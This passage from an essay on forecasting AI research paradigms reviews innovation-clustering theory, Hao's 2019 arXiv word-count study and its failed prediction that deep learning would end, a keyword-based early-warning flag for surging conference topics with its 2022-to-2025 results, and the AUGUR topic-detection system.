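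The innovations did cluster, but Silverberg reports that the clustering looked purely random, with no regular cycle and no sign that one innovation set off others. *Breaking the waves*, which fits these random-arrival models to a combined list of innovations, supports only the weakest version of the clustering theory, which is that the number of innovations varies more than it would if they arrived independently. If AI paradigms cluster similarly, a count that averages three would typically vary by more than 1.7, and the AI test would be even less able to distinguish the models.

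Mensch had also noticed that inventions were spread more randomly over time than innovations. He argued that businesses ignore new ideas while the old technology is profitable and take them up when profits fall. Alexander similarly expects AI laboratories to try other approaches once language models stop improving. In both accounts, the date of success depends on the state of the old technology and very little on the number of new ideas.

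### The 2019 forecast that deep learning might end

Some forecasters have used publication data more directly, by looking at which topics the papers cover. For her 2019 study, Hao downloaded the abstracts of all 16,625 papers in the "artificial intelligence" section of the main preprint server, from 1993 to November 2018, and tracked how often words appeared. She found that words linked to hand-written rules, such as "logic" and "constraint", became less common as the field moved to machine learning around 2000. Neural networks took over from the other machine learning methods in the early 2010s, and more recently reinforcement learning had grown quickly.

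The study is best known for suggesting that the era of deep learning might soon end. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that the 2020s should be no different from earlier decades, each of which had brought a new dominant technique. The paper counts didn't support this forecast, because neural networks were still rising and most of the decades in the pattern came before the data began. The forecast also assumed a regular cycle, which the economists looked for in their longer lists and didn't find.

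Deep learning had not ended by December 2026, since all the leading language models are deep neural networks. Whether the 2020s have had their own dominant technique depends on how techniques are classified. Lu and colleagues count large language models as a new breakthrough, while Hao's categories would group them with neural networks, making neural networks the dominant technique for a second decade in a row.

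The trends in Hao's data held up better than the forecast. Reinforcement learning became an important part of training chatbots and reasoning models. But none of her three trends pointed to the Transformer, which Google had published about a year and a half earlier. She looked at only one section of the server, and many papers on language go into another.

### An early-warning sign for topics

Khanbayov and Kurban made a more careful attempt. They extracted keywords from 80,814 papers accepted at the five leading conferences and counted the papers on each topic year by year. The surges in language models and diffusion models took one to three years, while the number of papers on reinforcement learning grew 8.7-fold between 2017 and 2025, barely faster than the conferences themselves.

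They then looked for signs that a surge was coming. A topic gets a warning flag if it meets four conditions:

- It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between five and 300 papers that year.

The table compares the flags that topics got in 2022 with what had happened by 2025.

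| | Surged by 2025 | Didn't surge |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

Flagged topics surged 27% of the time, compared with 7% for unflagged topics. The false alarms included federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on many separate devices. It peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 level. The surges that the sign missed included interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, which grew 4.4-fold. The word had been in use too long for the sign to flag it.

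The test was probably a little easier than a real forecast. Khanbayov and Kurban chose the four conditions after studying five past surges, and at least three of those, including language models and diffusion models, happened mostly after 2021. The thresholds came from data up to 2021, but the choice of conditions was based partly on later years that were meant to be held out for the test. The study's ranking of popular topics also lists "large language model" and "large language models" separately. If the test did the same, it counted some surges twice.

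The test's main limitation for spotting a new paradigm is that it covered only topics with at least ten papers in 2022, so it could not include an approach that nobody had named yet. The sign can also appear after the new paradigm has arrived. "Reasoning" is the strongest candidate in the 2025 data, where the keyword rose from 47 papers to 216 in a year, but OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model in September 2024.

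In the 2025 data, 126 topics are flagged. If the flag works as well as it did before, about 34 of them will surge. One of the flagged topics, state space models, could replace the Transformer itself. These networks keep a compact running summary of a text, whereas a Transformer compares every word with every other. They had 42 papers in 2025, about 0.2% of the total, and tripling would take them to 126 papers. That growth would show that interest in state space models had increased, but not whether they worked better than Transformers.

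### Forecasts that nobody scored

Forecasters have rarely made such predictions in advance and then checked them. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), which proposes a way to judge them fairly, reviews earlier attempts. One paper forecast exceptional growth after 2018 for ten named research communities, with a promise to score the forecast once data through 2021 were available. The 2026 review found no sign that anyone did. Another project identified emerging topics and cited the prizes some of them later won, but did not report how many of its picks failed.

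A system called AUGUR comes closest to forecasting paradigms, because it tries to detect topics before they have names. It looks for older topics whose researchers are collaborating at an increasing pace, on the theory that these collaborations produce new topics. In a test on 1,408 computer science topics that appeared between 2000 and 2011, up to 86% of its predictions for the early years matched real new topics, and it detected as many as 76% of the new topics from those years. Both figures were lower for later years, perhaps because some predicted topics had not yet appeared in the reference data.

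A topic needed only five publications to count as new in that test, and well over a hundred topics qualified each year. Lu and colleagues find three breakthroughs in 14 years. They also argue that neither publication data nor peer reviewers' judgments can reliably identify the research that will start the next cycle.
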